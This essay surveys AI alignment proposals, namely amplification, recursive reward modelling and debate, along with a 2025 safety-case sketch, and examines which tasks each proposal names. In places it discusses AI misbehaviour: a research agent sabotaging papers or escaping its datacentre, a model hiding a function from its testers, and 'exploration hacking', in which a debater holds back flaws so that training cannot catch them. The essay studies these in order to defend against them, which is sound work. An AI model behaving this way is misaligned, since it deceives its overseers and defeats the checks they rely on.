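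The company case looks less promising when worked through. Suppose a chief executive is deciding whether to close a factory. Developers train a model on years of sales, costs and competitors' behaviour, and then look inside it. The executive would like to know which choice is best, but Hubinger points out that a model able to answer questions about the best action is probably running some kind of optimisation, which the safety check is meant to rule out. The executive may have to take only facts about demand and costs from the model and make the decision alone. That might be good enough, but a rival whose AI recommends a decision could well be faster.

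Hubinger writes in the introduction that a good plan should help reduce existential risk. It could do so by providing a model of how to build safe AI, assisting with alignment research, or giving its owners a decisive strategic advantage. These uses differ from the economic niches that define performance competitiveness. STEM AI could make its owners rich and still be useless for alignment research, so a single verdict on its performance would be misleading.

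### Plans sorted by the difficulty they skip

In 2022 Soares reviewed about 15 approaches in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*. He sorted them by whether they deal with the sharp left turn, the point at which a system's abilities outgrow its alignment. By his rough tally, about three approaches, all supported by MIRI, tackle part of this difficulty. One or two more might help if they succeeded far better than he expects, and about two would add a little safety if other research solved the main problem. At least nine assume the difficulty won't arise or try to avoid it.

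Soares uses tasks mainly to measure difficulty. He criticises a plan for training AI to be truthful by comparing it with building an AI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Nobody wants such an AI, but it would be easier to build than one that makes two identical strawberries, because it doesn't have to be corrigible and "diamond" is a simpler concept than "strawberry". He thinks researchers have basically no idea how to build even this AI, and that truth is a much harder concept than diamond. He can make this comparison without specifying what questions the truthful AI would answer.

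He similarly treats Drexler's services as an attempt to have people and narrow AI systems carry out a pivotal act. He expects that either the services will be too weak to matter or one of them will contain a general AI that still needs aligning. He gives little weight to the individual jobs, as in Dai's table.

John Wentworth, whose work on natural abstractions was one of the few approaches Soares praised, gave a reason in the comments for sorting plans this way. He argued that researchers often see similar obstacles across many plans, so once they have a good idea of the obstacle, they can save a lot of time by setting aside plans that don't address it. But that depends on having found the right obstacle, and Rohin Shah, one of the researchers Soares criticised, replied that the sharp left turn was unlikely.

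Sorting by difficulty can also misclassify a plan. A co-author of the truthfulness work replied that it was never meant to solve the hard part of alignment. It was meant partly to create an institution that would leave society better able to face such challenges, and partly to attract talented people to related problems. Soares had warned that his dialogues featured imaginary versions of the researchers, and he had not checked most of the dialogues with them. If he had recorded what each plan was for, he might have noticed the mismatch.

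One commenter thought Christiano found Soares and Yudkowsky too vague about problems, while they found other researchers too vague about solutions. Christiano disagreed. He considered his group, the Alignment Research Center, concrete about both, because it writes down specific algorithms and then looks for cases in which they do the wrong thing. He thought the real disagreement was about what kind of concreteness is possible or desirable.

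Christiano's cases are specific about how an AI might think. In one, an AI searches internally for policies that work well. In another, patterns of thought spread inside an AI because they are good at gaining influence there. These cases would be much the same whether the AI was designing drugs or running a warehouse. Both sides were asking for more detail, but neither asked here for an example of a task.

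### The 2025 review and its table

Arb Research publishes an annual review of technical AI safety. The third edition, from 2025, sorts about 800 links into agendas, which are lines of research with similar methods or aims, or the same people. An online table has ten columns, which list each agenda's name, section of the review, summary, number of papers, estimated full-time staff, "target case", approach, problems addressed, funders and some of the people involved.

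In the table, "target case" means how difficult alignment turns out to be in the world an agenda is meant for, not what the AI would be used for. The values are average, pessimistic and worst case. In the worst case, many systems seek power, deceive people without any practice and hide messages in their output. The notes also define an optimistic case, in which a model's written reasoning faithfully reflects its thinking and deception is hard to learn, but no agenda in the table has that label.

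Tasks are most likely to appear in the summaries. The table has summaries for 74 agendas, but none for its entries on five companies and China. Eight of the 74 summaries name a job that an AI would do for people or a kind of output it would produce. This count excludes dangerous behaviour that evaluators look for, such as self-replication, and phrases as broad as "useful work" or "scientific progress".

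In seven of the eight agendas, the AI works on AI. Two have weaker models supervise stronger ones, and another uses existing models to improve and align later ones. The other four have AI explain models, predict the results of methods for inspecting them, write training data such as critiques, or block attempts to get around a model's safeguards. Only guaranteed safe AI, which aims for outputs with a quantitative guarantee of safety, has an AI produce things for wider use, and its examples, "code" and "control systems", are very general. The closest thing to a named task is describing what activates a particular neuron in a model, and one wrong description would do little harm.

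Another reader might exclude the safeguards, because the summary doesn't say that an AI runs all of them, or include "scientific progress". These choices could change the total by two or three, but tasks would still be uncommon in the summaries. A more serious limit is that each summary is only a sentence or two long, and the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry. A paper may contain a careful worked example that its summary doesn't mention, so the count is better evidence of what the reviewers chose to record than of what the research contains.

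The full review also gives many agendas a "theory of change", an explanation of how the research would help, as did the first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*. A few of these explanations name uses, so including them would raise the count somewhat. For example, the theory of change for Scientist AI, which would build models that understand the world without acting in it, suggests using those models to double-check actions that other AI agents propose. Readers don't seem to have asked for tasks either. One commenter on *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024) suggested a summary table with the standard alignment problems as an axis.

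*Orthodox Problems* (2025), from Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, lists 13 alignment problems, based on a list by the researcher David Dalrymple, and the number of agendas that could help with each. It lists 29 agendas for the problem of goals that generalise wrongly to new situations, and 26 for AI that fools its human supervisors. Two of the problems correspond closely to Yudkowsky's objections to pivotal acts. The review lists one agenda for the problem that such an act may require dangerous capabilities, and none for the problem that the plan may be too complex for people to understand.

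These two problems get surprisingly little attention, given that they depend more than most on what someone wants the AI to do. One possible reason is that many researchers reject pivotal acts. Another is that Arb Research's review mostly captures work on problems that people already know how to write papers about, and it is hard to write a paper about checking a plan nobody has chosen. The numbers are also the reviewers' best guesses about what each agenda would help with if it succeeded.

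### Purposes and uses in 2026

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives more space to the question. Its headings are still stages in developing trustworthy systems rather than uses, but "Defining the system's purpose" comes before building the system and verifying that it works as specified. The fog-landing example follows the same order.

In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) distinguish three concepts of alignment and the research programmes behind them. They argue that a measure can promote alignment in one sense and damage it in another, because researchers worry about different threats and hold different values. They want researchers to identify the possible harms and benefits of AI more precisely. That would be easier with a particular use of AI in mind, but they classify alignment by concept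 rather than by use.

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a 2026 survey of uses. It audits benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare models, and begins with two hypothetical medical systems built on the same model. When asked about a drug interaction, one system answers immediately. The other first asks for the patient's history, current medicines and allergies, and won't give a definite answer without them. A test of the model alone can't distinguish the two systems, though the difference would matter to a doctor.

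Vishwarupe and colleagues audited 11 benchmarks, rather than alignment proposals. Two trained coders scored each benchmark from 0 to 2 on eight features of real use. Only τ-bench got full marks for a realistic workflow, because it tests agents that use tools under the policies of a particular business domain. None of the 11, nor any of five more that the coders added later, measured whether a system helps its users check its answers. In a separate experiment with 180 transcripts, the same instruction to support checking raised one model to the maximum score but made no measurable difference to another, so developers can't assume a safeguard that works with one model will work with another. Vishwarupe and colleagues also offer a reporting template that would show how far a paper's evidence is from its claims about deployment.

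A survey of a neighbouring field shows that it is feasible to record whether systems have been tried. *Whose Good, Whose Place?* (2026) covers AI agents intended for social good and classifies 108 papers by whether anyone had deployed or tested the system, or had only described or simulated it. Of these, 28 (26 per cent) had a deployment or test. The share was 25 per cent for papers published after 2023 and 28 per cent for earlier ones, so the arrival of agents based on language models made little difference. The survey concludes that the gap between proposal and practice exists across the whole field, which is a little too confident for some of its comparisons. For example, the 43 per cent share for teams of people and AI is based on three papers out of seven.

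## Amplification and recursive reward modelling, tasks named and tasks tried

Imitative amplification, one of the plans in Hubinger's overview, is a form of scalable oversight. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives three examples of tasks that call for it: setting economic policy, advancing science and managing the security of a large computer network. People might be able to judge an economic policy after several years of results, but that is very slow feedback for training a model. The paper proposes building feedback for such tasks from answers to easier questions.

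### Answering a question with copies of a model

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the idea with the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. A person who doesn't know can ask a model for the population of Denmark, the number of pineapples an average Dane eats in a year, and how long pineapples stay in storage. If the answers are six million people, one pineapple and two weeks, the person can estimate that there are about 230,000 pineapples.

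Developers do this with many questions and train the model on each question and the person's final answer, so that it learns to answer directly. The improved model then helps the person answer somewhat harder questions in the next round. At first the model answers at random and its help is useless, so the person can answer only simple questions. The model learns to copy those answers. To save the person's time, developers also train a second model to imitate how the person splits questions and combines the answers.

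If all goes well, the final model approximates the work of an enormous team of people who each handle one small question. The team doesn't need to be efficient, because the model can still learn from ten copies of itself that together do only 10 per cent better than one. Nobody has to write down what makes an answer good, because the person shows this by how they combine the smaller answers.

Christiano and colleagues point out that the finished model might solve a problem in a totally different way from the person, rather than in the same small steps. They count this as an advantage, since working through separate pieces can be very inefficient. But it also means that someone who could follow every step during training may not be able to follow the finished model.

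A helper can also mislead the person without making a mistake. A helper that sees only the question about storage might reasonably think of tinned pineapples and answer two years, which would raise the estimate to 12 million.

As a realistic task, Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing two designs for a public transit system. People may judge the designs poorly, and evidence about how well a design worked takes ten years to arrive. An appendix splits the question into each design's usefulness, its cost, and any risks or problems, then splits some of these further. For example, to forecast how many people will travel, copies of the model look at current use, correct for measurement errors and extrapolate. To estimate construction costs, they find similar projects and work out how this one differs. The person still has to decide how much to care about costs in the distant future, and the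 model is supposed to learn such value judgements in the process.

The outline is a serious attempt to show the steps for a particular task, but it consists entirely of questions. No helper estimates a cost, let alone gets one wrong, so it is unclear what the person would do about a bad answer. The outline also never breaks down the search for risks into smaller tasks, though an oversight there could kill passengers.

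### Helpers that check a novel or a chip

In recursive reward modelling, the helpers assist a person in judging an agent's work. In the basic version, the person gives feedback unaided, developers train a reward model to predict that feedback, and the agent learns to do whatever the reward model scores highly. This relies on judging being easier than doing. Jan Leike, then head of DeepMind's agent alignment team, explains in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019) that people can tell from a video whether an agent has done a backflip even if they can't do one themselves. When the work is too complicated for a person to judge alone, other agents help, and developers train them in the same way on their narrower jobs. Leike and colleagues regard this as a form of amplification.

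One example of recursive reward modelling is training an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading the whole book each time the agent needs feedback would take a very long time, so helper agents summarise the plot, check the spelling and grammar, describe how the characters develop and assess the flow of the prose. A person then judges the novel using these reports. Most educated people could do the helpers' jobs, so training the helpers looks feasible, but writing a novel is a very low-stakes task.

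Leike and colleagues' other example is an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper. A second agent checks whether the first ran the experiments correctly and reported them accurately. The stakes could be high if, for instance, doctors acted on the results, but Leike and colleagues don't say what the experiments are about. They say their research direction is not a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out, which excuses some of the missing detail.

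The Future of Life Institute interview describes a harder task, designing a computer chip. The agent produces a diagram too complicated for even a chip design expert to understand fully. But the expert knows which properties matter, such as how many calculations the chip can do per second and how it handles heat. A separate helper covers each property. One might write a document about the chip's thermal properties, and another might produce a benchmark result for how the chip would perform if built. The expert uses this information to give the agent feedback.

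If the thermal document is too hard to judge, the expert splits that job too, and keeps splitting until a person can judge every remaining job directly. Leike expected experts to choose these splits by hand, and thought three to five levels would probably be enough for many tasks. Developers train the helpers from the bottom level up. They then train one model to predict the verdict of the whole tree of helpers and people, and the designing agent learns from that model's scores.

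These steps are unusually clear, but the list of properties is incomplete. Leike mentions speed and heat, then says "and so on". Suppose a hospital uses the chip to control ventilators. The chip is fast and stays cool, but it freezes when it receives a rare combination of signals, which none of the helpers was checking for. In their paper, Leike and colleagues warn that if people neglect some aspect of a task, the agent may optimise that aspect in an undesirable direction. They suggest that one agent could propose the list of things to check while another looks for omissions. In the interview, Leike describes this as work for the very distant future.

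The example also doesn't cover what happens when a helper gets the temperature wrong, or who tests the first chips before a hospital relies on them. The paper suggests some general ways to prevent unacceptable outcomes, such as training a separate model to block certain actions. That could work well for one danger the paper mentions, a cooking robot reaching for a poisonous ingredient. It is harder to see how it would work for the chip, where the harmful action is drawing one small part of a diagram that nobody can read.

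Recursive reward modelling was still only an idea in 2019. Leike explained that it was difficult to test because researchers needed a task that was too hard for people to judge directly but easy enough for the AI of the time. One possible task was to train an agent to play chess while pretending that no program could recognise checkmate. An amateur would be the judge, and a helper would colour the squares under attack to make checkmate easier to see. Leike didn't find this very attractive, because AI could already play chess and simpler experiments could show how much a judge's mistakes matter.

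### What researchers have run

Christiano and colleagues tried amplification on five problems that ordinary computer programs can solve. In one, a rule sends each of 64 items to some item in the same set, and the model has to work out where an item ends up after the rule is applied many times. You can find the result of applying it 20 times by asking where the item is after 10, and then where another 10 take it from there. Another problem was finding the shortest route between two points in a network.

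A short program did the splitting in place of a person. The model learned to solve all five problems almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. Training used the splitting program 6,000 to 24,000 times, depending on the problem, whereas learning from correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Amplification used about twice as much computation per question.

This is good evidence that the cycle can work without a supply of correct answers, even though the model learns partly from its own earlier output. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that it gives no evidence about whether people can split up interesting real-world tasks. In the problem with 64 items, the second half of the work needs only the item's position from the first half, and few real questions can be split into parts that depend so little on each other.

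*Solving math problems by relay* describes another group's attempt to split problems among people, in the autumn of 2018. Each participant spent ten minutes on a programming problem, then passed the code and notes to someone who hadn't seen the problem. The group solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One participant remembers receiving a ten-page document, and in a few cases it took the full ten minutes just to read the problem and what others had tried. Participants made progress most easily when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

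One of the people behind the experiment did not think it showed much about splitting problems in general, since the choice of problems, the teams or the software could have caused the difficulty. The inefficiency also matters less for amplification than it might seem, because it would slow training but the finished model answers by itself, without a relay. It would be much worse if there were important problems that no chain of people could solve.

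In the most ambitious of these trials, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise novels. They worked at OpenAI in a team that Leike and Christiano managed. A program cuts each book into about 200 short passages. The model summarises each passage, then summarises those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and repeats this until one summary covers the whole book. At every level, people write example summaries or choose the better of two model summaries, and need to read only the text the model is summarising. Having someone read the whole book instead would cost over 50 times as much per example.

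For the final test, two people read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. More than 5 per cent of the best model's summaries got a 6 and more than 15 per cent got a 5, scores that people's summaries sometimes got too. On average, though, the model's summaries were significantly worse than people's, and they often read like lists of events. One version, trained only to imitate people's summaries, says in its account of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* that a woman called Laura has breast cancer, then moves straight to US policy in the Middle East.

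Summarising a plot is one of the helpers' jobs in the fantasy novel example, so this trial shows how reliable that helper might have been in 2021. Leike and colleagues had left open whether the helpers' mistakes lead to larger mistakes further up, and in this trial they did. Summaries of whole books scored significantly lower than any of the separate steps, because errors from every level ended up in the final summary. Training the model on all levels of the tree did no better than training it on just the first small part, and the last model trained on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it.

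EleutherAI, a research group, found a similar pattern when it gave GPT-3 arithmetic problems with brackets inside brackets. With one level of nesting, working in steps raised the model's accuracy from 15 to 66 per cent. With three levels, it raised accuracy from under 2 to 17 per cent. A single wrong step was enough to make the final answer wrong.

GPT-3 was far weaker than current models, so these scores are a poor guide to what splitting would achieve now. Better models make fewer mistakes, but a large tree can still contain several. If each of 200 helpers is right 99 per cent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all of them are right is about 13 per cent. A book summary can still be useful with a few errors, but a single error might invalidate a safety check on a ventilator chip.

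*EnsemW2S* (2025) also combines weak supervisors without splitting the task. It trains several weak models on human-labelled examples, then merges their predictions one token (a word or part of a word) at a time to train a stronger model. The stronger model improved, even on types of data it hadn't trained on. The method serves the same purpose as amplification, but the weak models all work on the same text, so the result is no evidence about which tasks people can divide.

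### A danger on two different pages

Christiano and colleagues also mention a hundred-page design document and the question "what are the largest risks when implementing this design?" The person reads only small parts of the document, when necessary. They hope the question will eventually break down into questions about isolated facts.

Suppose the document describes a metro tunnel. According to page 12, the pumps that keep the tunnel dry run on the main electricity supply. According to page 80, staff switch off the main supply during a flood so that nobody is electrocuted. Each arrangement is sensible, but together they mean the pumps will stop when the tunnel floods, and passengers could drown.

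The obvious way to split the question is to give each helper one page. The helper with page 12 finds nothing wrong, and neither does the helper with page 80. The person receives a hundred accurate reports and concludes that the design is safe. The next model then learns to give this answer directly, with no reports for anyone to review.

The person could give each helper two pages instead. There are 4,950 pairs of pages, which is manageable for a model, but finding a danger that depends on three pages would take 161,700 checks. A better approach is to split the question by function, asking which equipment has to work in an emergency, what that equipment depends on, and what could interrupt each of those things. Asking what could interrupt the main supply leads to page 80. This takes far fewer helpers, but it works only because the person already knows that dependencies are a common source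 of danger. Any engineer would know that about a tunnel, but perhaps nobody would know what to ask about a completely new technology.

Wu and colleagues found milder versions of this problem in real books. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear this is for a dance, but the model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. In a mystery, an early detail may turn out to be important only much later. Some themes aren't in any single passage. A growing resentment, for example, may show only in details too small for a chapter summary.

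The people who gave feedback during training were unlikely to catch such omissions, because they compared each summary only with the text the model had received. A summary of the whole book could summarise the chapter summaries very well and still leave out the main theme.

The tree often lets a person who doubts a particular claim, such as the marriage proposal, trace it back to the original passage. This partly answers the question of how a method handles failure, but it doesn't work when something is missing, as in the tunnel example, because there is no claim to trace. Switching off the main supply before opening day and watching the pumps would reveal the fault immediately, but amplification doesn't guarantee that anyone will think of that test.

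### Yudkowsky's one-day agents

Yudkowsky's *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018) is mainly about whether small parts can be safe and still add up to something capable enough. Christiano had described a group of people who each work for one day and pass messages to one another, without anyone seeing the whole problem. Yudkowsky asks how such a group could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that depends on fairly advanced calculus. In his example, each member starts the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. He chose this method because he couldn't think of a simple metaphor that would explain it to someone who doesn't understand the mathematics.

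Yudkowsky suspects that the group could succeed only if its members blindly carried out the steps of some larger program. Their good intentions then wouldn't protect anyone, because they wouldn't understand Hessian-free optimisation and so couldn't tell whether the program was using it for good or evil.

More capable members might understand it, but developers would then need an AI that can imitate such people. Yudkowsky thinks that even an AI able to imitate people with an IQ of 90 for one day would be a powerful general AI, and clever enough to hide things from its developers. A perfect imitation of a good person would be as safe as that person, but one that only looks right to human judges could have any number of hidden flaws. He compares this to asking an AI for a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. It is easy to test whether the program solves the cube, but much harder to rule out that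 it also uses the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. The helpers that measure the chip's speed and temperature could miss a hidden function in the same way.

In replies included in the critique, Christiano agrees that safe parts don't automatically make a safe whole and that perfect imitation isn't realistic. In his view, a system becomes misaligned because something inside it is optimising for the wrong result. He wants to start with weak agents that don't have this problem, combine them without introducing it, and repeat. To find hidden extras like the phone signals, a smarter overseer would examine how the weaker agent thinks, and developers would look for situations where the agent is especially likely to behave badly. He considers both problems hard. If they can be solved, an imitation can be much less intelligent than a person without becoming dangerous, and amplification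 has to make up for the lost ability.

This is a good reply to the charge that he assumes safety will carry over from the parts to the whole, but it doesn't explain how the one-day agents would invent anything. Christiano thought that he and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about how well mental work can be split up, and he wanted to test this on simple tasks where they expected different results. Yudkowsky's task was unsuitable because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. The five problems that Christiano and colleagues published later that year couldn't settle the matter, since the researchers already knew how to split them. A single powerful model that invented a new algorithm wouldn't settle it either, because Yudkowsky is asking about many limited models.

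In the comments, people disagreed about how long each agent needs. A defender of the proposal, apparently Christiano, asked whether 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could really not match one scientist working for a year. The defender thought they could at least work out how to upload a human brain, since different people could explore different approaches and test different hypotheses. The sceptic accepted that a week might be enough, because each scientist would have time to learn what others had discovered and add to it. But the sceptic expected scientists with only ten minutes each to become "human transistors", passing on signals they didn't understand. Some of the relay participants, who also had ten minutes each, ran out of time before they understood their problem.

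The defender suggested splitting up the knowledge as well as the work. One person could handle one constraint on a theory and someone else another, and both could refer to the theory that satisfies the two constraints without understanding all of it. Sudden creative insights are harder to split. A brute-force search could replace them by trying a huge number of possible solutions, but it might find one that fools whoever evaluates it. The defender therefore thought a task people can't split might still be safe to give to such a system, as long as they could split the job of checking the result. This condition is easier to meet for a new algorithm, which people can at least run and measure, than for the tunnel, where checking that a list of risks is complete is about as hard as writing it.

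## Debate, from a holiday question to an AI research agent

In debate, developers reward a second AI system for pointing out what the first one got wrong or left out. In the metro tunnel example, the first system might answer that the design is safe. The second could win by citing the two pages that together show the pumps would stop in a flood. The judge would read two pages instead of a hundred, and wouldn't need to know in advance what kind of danger to look for.

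*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a method in which two systems see the same question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a person then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, so one system's gain is the other's loss. The method depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, systems that train against each other for long enough should learn that honesty wins. After training, developers can use the system's first answer without holding a debate, because the debates were only a source of reward.

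### A holiday, a count of primes and six pixels

The paper's first example is the question of where to go on holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express passport service takes only two weeks. They continue until one can say nothing more that could change the traveller's mind. If the first system switches from Alaska to Hawaii, it loses, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska.

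A full comparison of Bali and Alaska would be an enormous tree of points and counterpoints. The debate follows a single path through it, so the traveller never hears about the beaches in Bali or the summer weather in Alaska. Irving and colleagues compare this to watching two professionals play Go. An amateur can't evaluate the moves, but the result of one game is still evidence of who plays better.

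Little is at stake in this example, and the traveller can easily phone the passport office. If nobody could check how long the express service takes, the last system to speak might win by making something up. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that debate is useless for deciding how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin. A debate therefore has to end at something the judge can see or already knows.

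In theory, debate lets a judge with modest abilities supervise very hard work. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below a billion. One debater gives a total and a count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent picks that half. The first debater then splits that half in the same way. After about 30 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A judge who can only check answers can supervise problems in the class NP, but perfect debaters extend this to PSPACE, which is probably a much larger class.

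Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. It named the right digit 59.4 per cent of the time with six random pixels and 48.2 per cent with four. Then two debaters who could see the whole image each claimed a digit, one honestly and one falsely, and took turns revealing pixels. The judge sided with the honest debater 88.9 per cent of the time with six pixels and 85.2 per cent with four.

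These figures somewhat exaggerate the improvement. In the debates, the judge chose between two digits instead of ten, although the liar could pick whichever false digit worked best. In a stricter version, the judge could name any digit, and every mistake counted as a win for the liar. The honest debater then won 74.4 per cent of the time with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four, still better than the judge's accuracy with random pixels. The debaters also could not lie about a pixel, whereas a system that argues in words can lie about almost anything.

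### A research agent in an isolated datacentre

Debate also has probably the most detailed worked example of any proposal for aligning superhuman AI, the 2025 safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues. All four worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* (2025), Pfau, one of the four, explains that the institute's alignment team uses safety cases to break a broad safety claim into smaller problems that people can work on in parallel.

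In the sketch, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman system for its own AI research. One copy helps developers plan and choose projects, and can't run code. A second copy does the research in the isolated datacentre mentioned earlier. Developers send it a question and let it work for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, after which it returns something like a research paper. Developers may not ask questions that involve value judgements.

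Buhl and colleagues give two sample questions for the agent. The first is how software that lets an AI operate a computer should decide which information to keep ready for reuse. The second is how to make each expert, one of the many sub-networks in some models, hold only one kind of knowledge, so that developers could make the model forget a subject by removing an expert. Buhl and colleagues expect such a task to take a person 5 to 15 days in 2025, not counting the time computers need to run the experiments.

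The strategy has four steps:

1. Developers choose a low-stakes setting.
2. They train the system through debate, under rules that make honesty the best strategy even for debaters with realistic computing power.
3. They obtain "exploration guarantees", which are evidence that the system isn't avoiding strategies that would have earned it more reward.
4. They keep training the system while they use it. Debates assess every answer and action, for instance on whether an action is the right next one for the research question. A "checker" version of the model also debates the finished paper several times, and developers use the paper only if it passes every time.

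To show that the system is safe, the company has to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to the best possible play.
2. Debaters who play that well make mistakes in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays small while the system is in use.
4. A system that makes so few mistakes can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues assume every mistake does as much harm as possible. They consider three dangers: false research, malicious code in the agent's output, and the agent's escape from the datacentre. They work through only the first. Sabotaging a paper takes some minimum number of bad actions, and the company calculates how likely the agent is to take that many in one run. As an invented example, an agent that takes 10,000 actions and errs in 0.1 per cent of them will make about ten mistakes. Sabotage is then unlikely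 if it takes 50 bad actions, but not if it takes five.

The second sample question suggests that the minimum could be very low. Suppose the agent removes an expert and reports that the model has forgotten the subject, but it tested the model only in English, and the model still answers questions about the subject in French. That one bad choice of test questions makes the paper's main conclusion false. Debate should handle this case well, because an opponent can win by pointing out that the agent never asked questions in French, which the judge can easily confirm. Debate would probably do worse if the dispute were about whether the experiment was worth running, since Buhl and colleagues accept that good taste in research may be hard to defend by step-by-step argument.

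The sketch describes how debates would fit into the agent's work, but contains no debate about its own questions on information storage and experts. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to showing one. In its example, an AI writes a large change to a program and a second AI reviews it. The reviewer claims that one function gives the wrong result for a certain input. The first AI goes through the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, which relies on a library of existing code. The first AI cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the company's live system runs a different version of the library. A person can quickly check which version the system runs without understanding the rest of the code.

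### How much a wrong decision may cost

The sketch states Christiano's definition of low stakes as a formula. Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, compared with what an aligned system would have done, and let k be the number of decisions the system makes before developers retrain it. The setting is low-stakes if ρ times k is small compared with everything at stake. If the training objective is also perfect, the total loss over T decisions is at most on the order of ρk√T, so the average loss per decision shrinks as the system keeps learning.

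In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues give a second version for a system that still makes mistakes after training. It adds a loss of ρ times the error rate times T. The table uses invented figures (ρ = $1,000, k = 100 and an error rate of 1 per cent) and ignores constant factors.

| Decisions (T) | Loss if every decision goes wrong | Limit with a perfect objective | Added loss from 1 per cent errors |
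|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $10 million | $10 million | $100,000 |
| 1 million | $1 billion | $100 million | $10 million |
| 100 million | $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| 10 billion | $10 trillion | $10 billion | $100 billion |

The formula gives no useful guarantee for the first 10,000 decisions, because its limit is no lower than the loss from getting every decision wrong. After a million decisions, the limit is a tenth of that loss. Eventually the remaining errors matter most, because they cost an average of $10 per decision however long the system runs. A company would therefore need a good estimate of the error rate as well as frequent retraining.

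If a single decision can cost $10 billion, the 100 decisions before the first retraining could cost $1 trillion. Retraining after every decision would still leave $10 billion at risk each time. The argument therefore doesn't extend to high-stakes tasks, for which the fourth claim is false by definition. The third claim also fails, because developers can no longer rely on correcting the system while it is in use. Developers would need another reason to believe that the system won't behave well in training but badly in use.

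The research agent's own setting may not be low-stakes. A false paper does little harm if other researchers try to reproduce the result first, but it could do enormous harm if the company relies on it to release a much more powerful model the following week. The stakes therefore depend partly on what people do with the paper, and resetting the datacentre can't control that. Buhl and colleagues think that early systems could do essential alignment research under low-stakes conditions if developers are careful enough, but they concede that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be low-stakes.

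They have two main hopes for high-stakes tasks. The first is that the system could debate possible actions before it takes any of them, and generate many candidates so that an occasional bad one matters less. That would help with the third claim, but by their account it would only partly repair the fourth. The second is that methods for finding situations where a model behaves badly could also produce realistic training data, so that the system would meet fewer new situations in use. They also think it plausible that human judges make fewer mistakes when a mistake would be severe. They offer no evidence for this, and a system trying to cause harm would have the most reason to mislead the judge in those cases.

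Irving has since moved to Resolution, a non-profit previously called Sequent that plans to combine several lines of alignment research. High-stakes tasks need principled reasons to expect good behaviour in controlled settings to carry over to settings that developers can't easily control, and the newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that Resolution's goal is to find such reasons.

### Boxes with nothing in them

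Buhl and colleagues draw the safety case as a diagram in which each claim leads down to a box for evidence. They left some boxes blank, so readers can see what the case lacks more precisely than in most proposals. They write that nobody can yet make a strong argument from the sketch.

One of the largest gaps is the exploration guarantee in step three. Training can reinforce only what a system tries. If a debater never mentions a certain flaw, perhaps because it doesn't want people to know about it, training can't reward it for mentioning the flaw. Researchers call this exploration hacking, and Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Exploration Hacking* that it is a possible problem for sufficiently capable models.

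Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to look for a debater holding back, but don't know whether any would work. In one, developers keep training one debater and leave the other unchanged. If the unchanged debater's score barely falls, there were probably few strong arguments against it left to find. But the same thing could happen if the debater in training was holding back too.

A second gap is that some false arguments are too hard to refute. The game with primes works because the opponent knows which half of the range is wrong. Suppose instead that a debater claims a huge number is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. The debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. A fast test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, so they know that at least one of the ten claims is false. To find out which, the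 honest debater would have to factor the number, which could take far too long. Arguments like this are called obfuscated arguments, and they have also come up in experiments with human debaters.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to solve this by changing what the honest debater has to do. One system, the prover, divides a claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, only has to give the probability that each is true. The prover then earns a reward by choosing a claim and correctly identifying whether the estimate for it is too high or too low. If exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor, the estimator can report this and give each range a 10 per cent chance of containing it. The prover can't identify the range either, so whichever it picks, the estimate will usually be only 10 percentage points too high, and the prover gains very little.

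They prove that an honest estimator can do well on average against a dishonest prover without vastly more computing power. Buhl and colleagues had relied on this protocol before its publication. Three of the authors later found and corrected an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, caused by the way it defined stability. The corrected limit on the estimator's computing needs still rises very steeply with the number of smaller claims at each step. One factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten, so the prover can't divide a problem into many parts at once.

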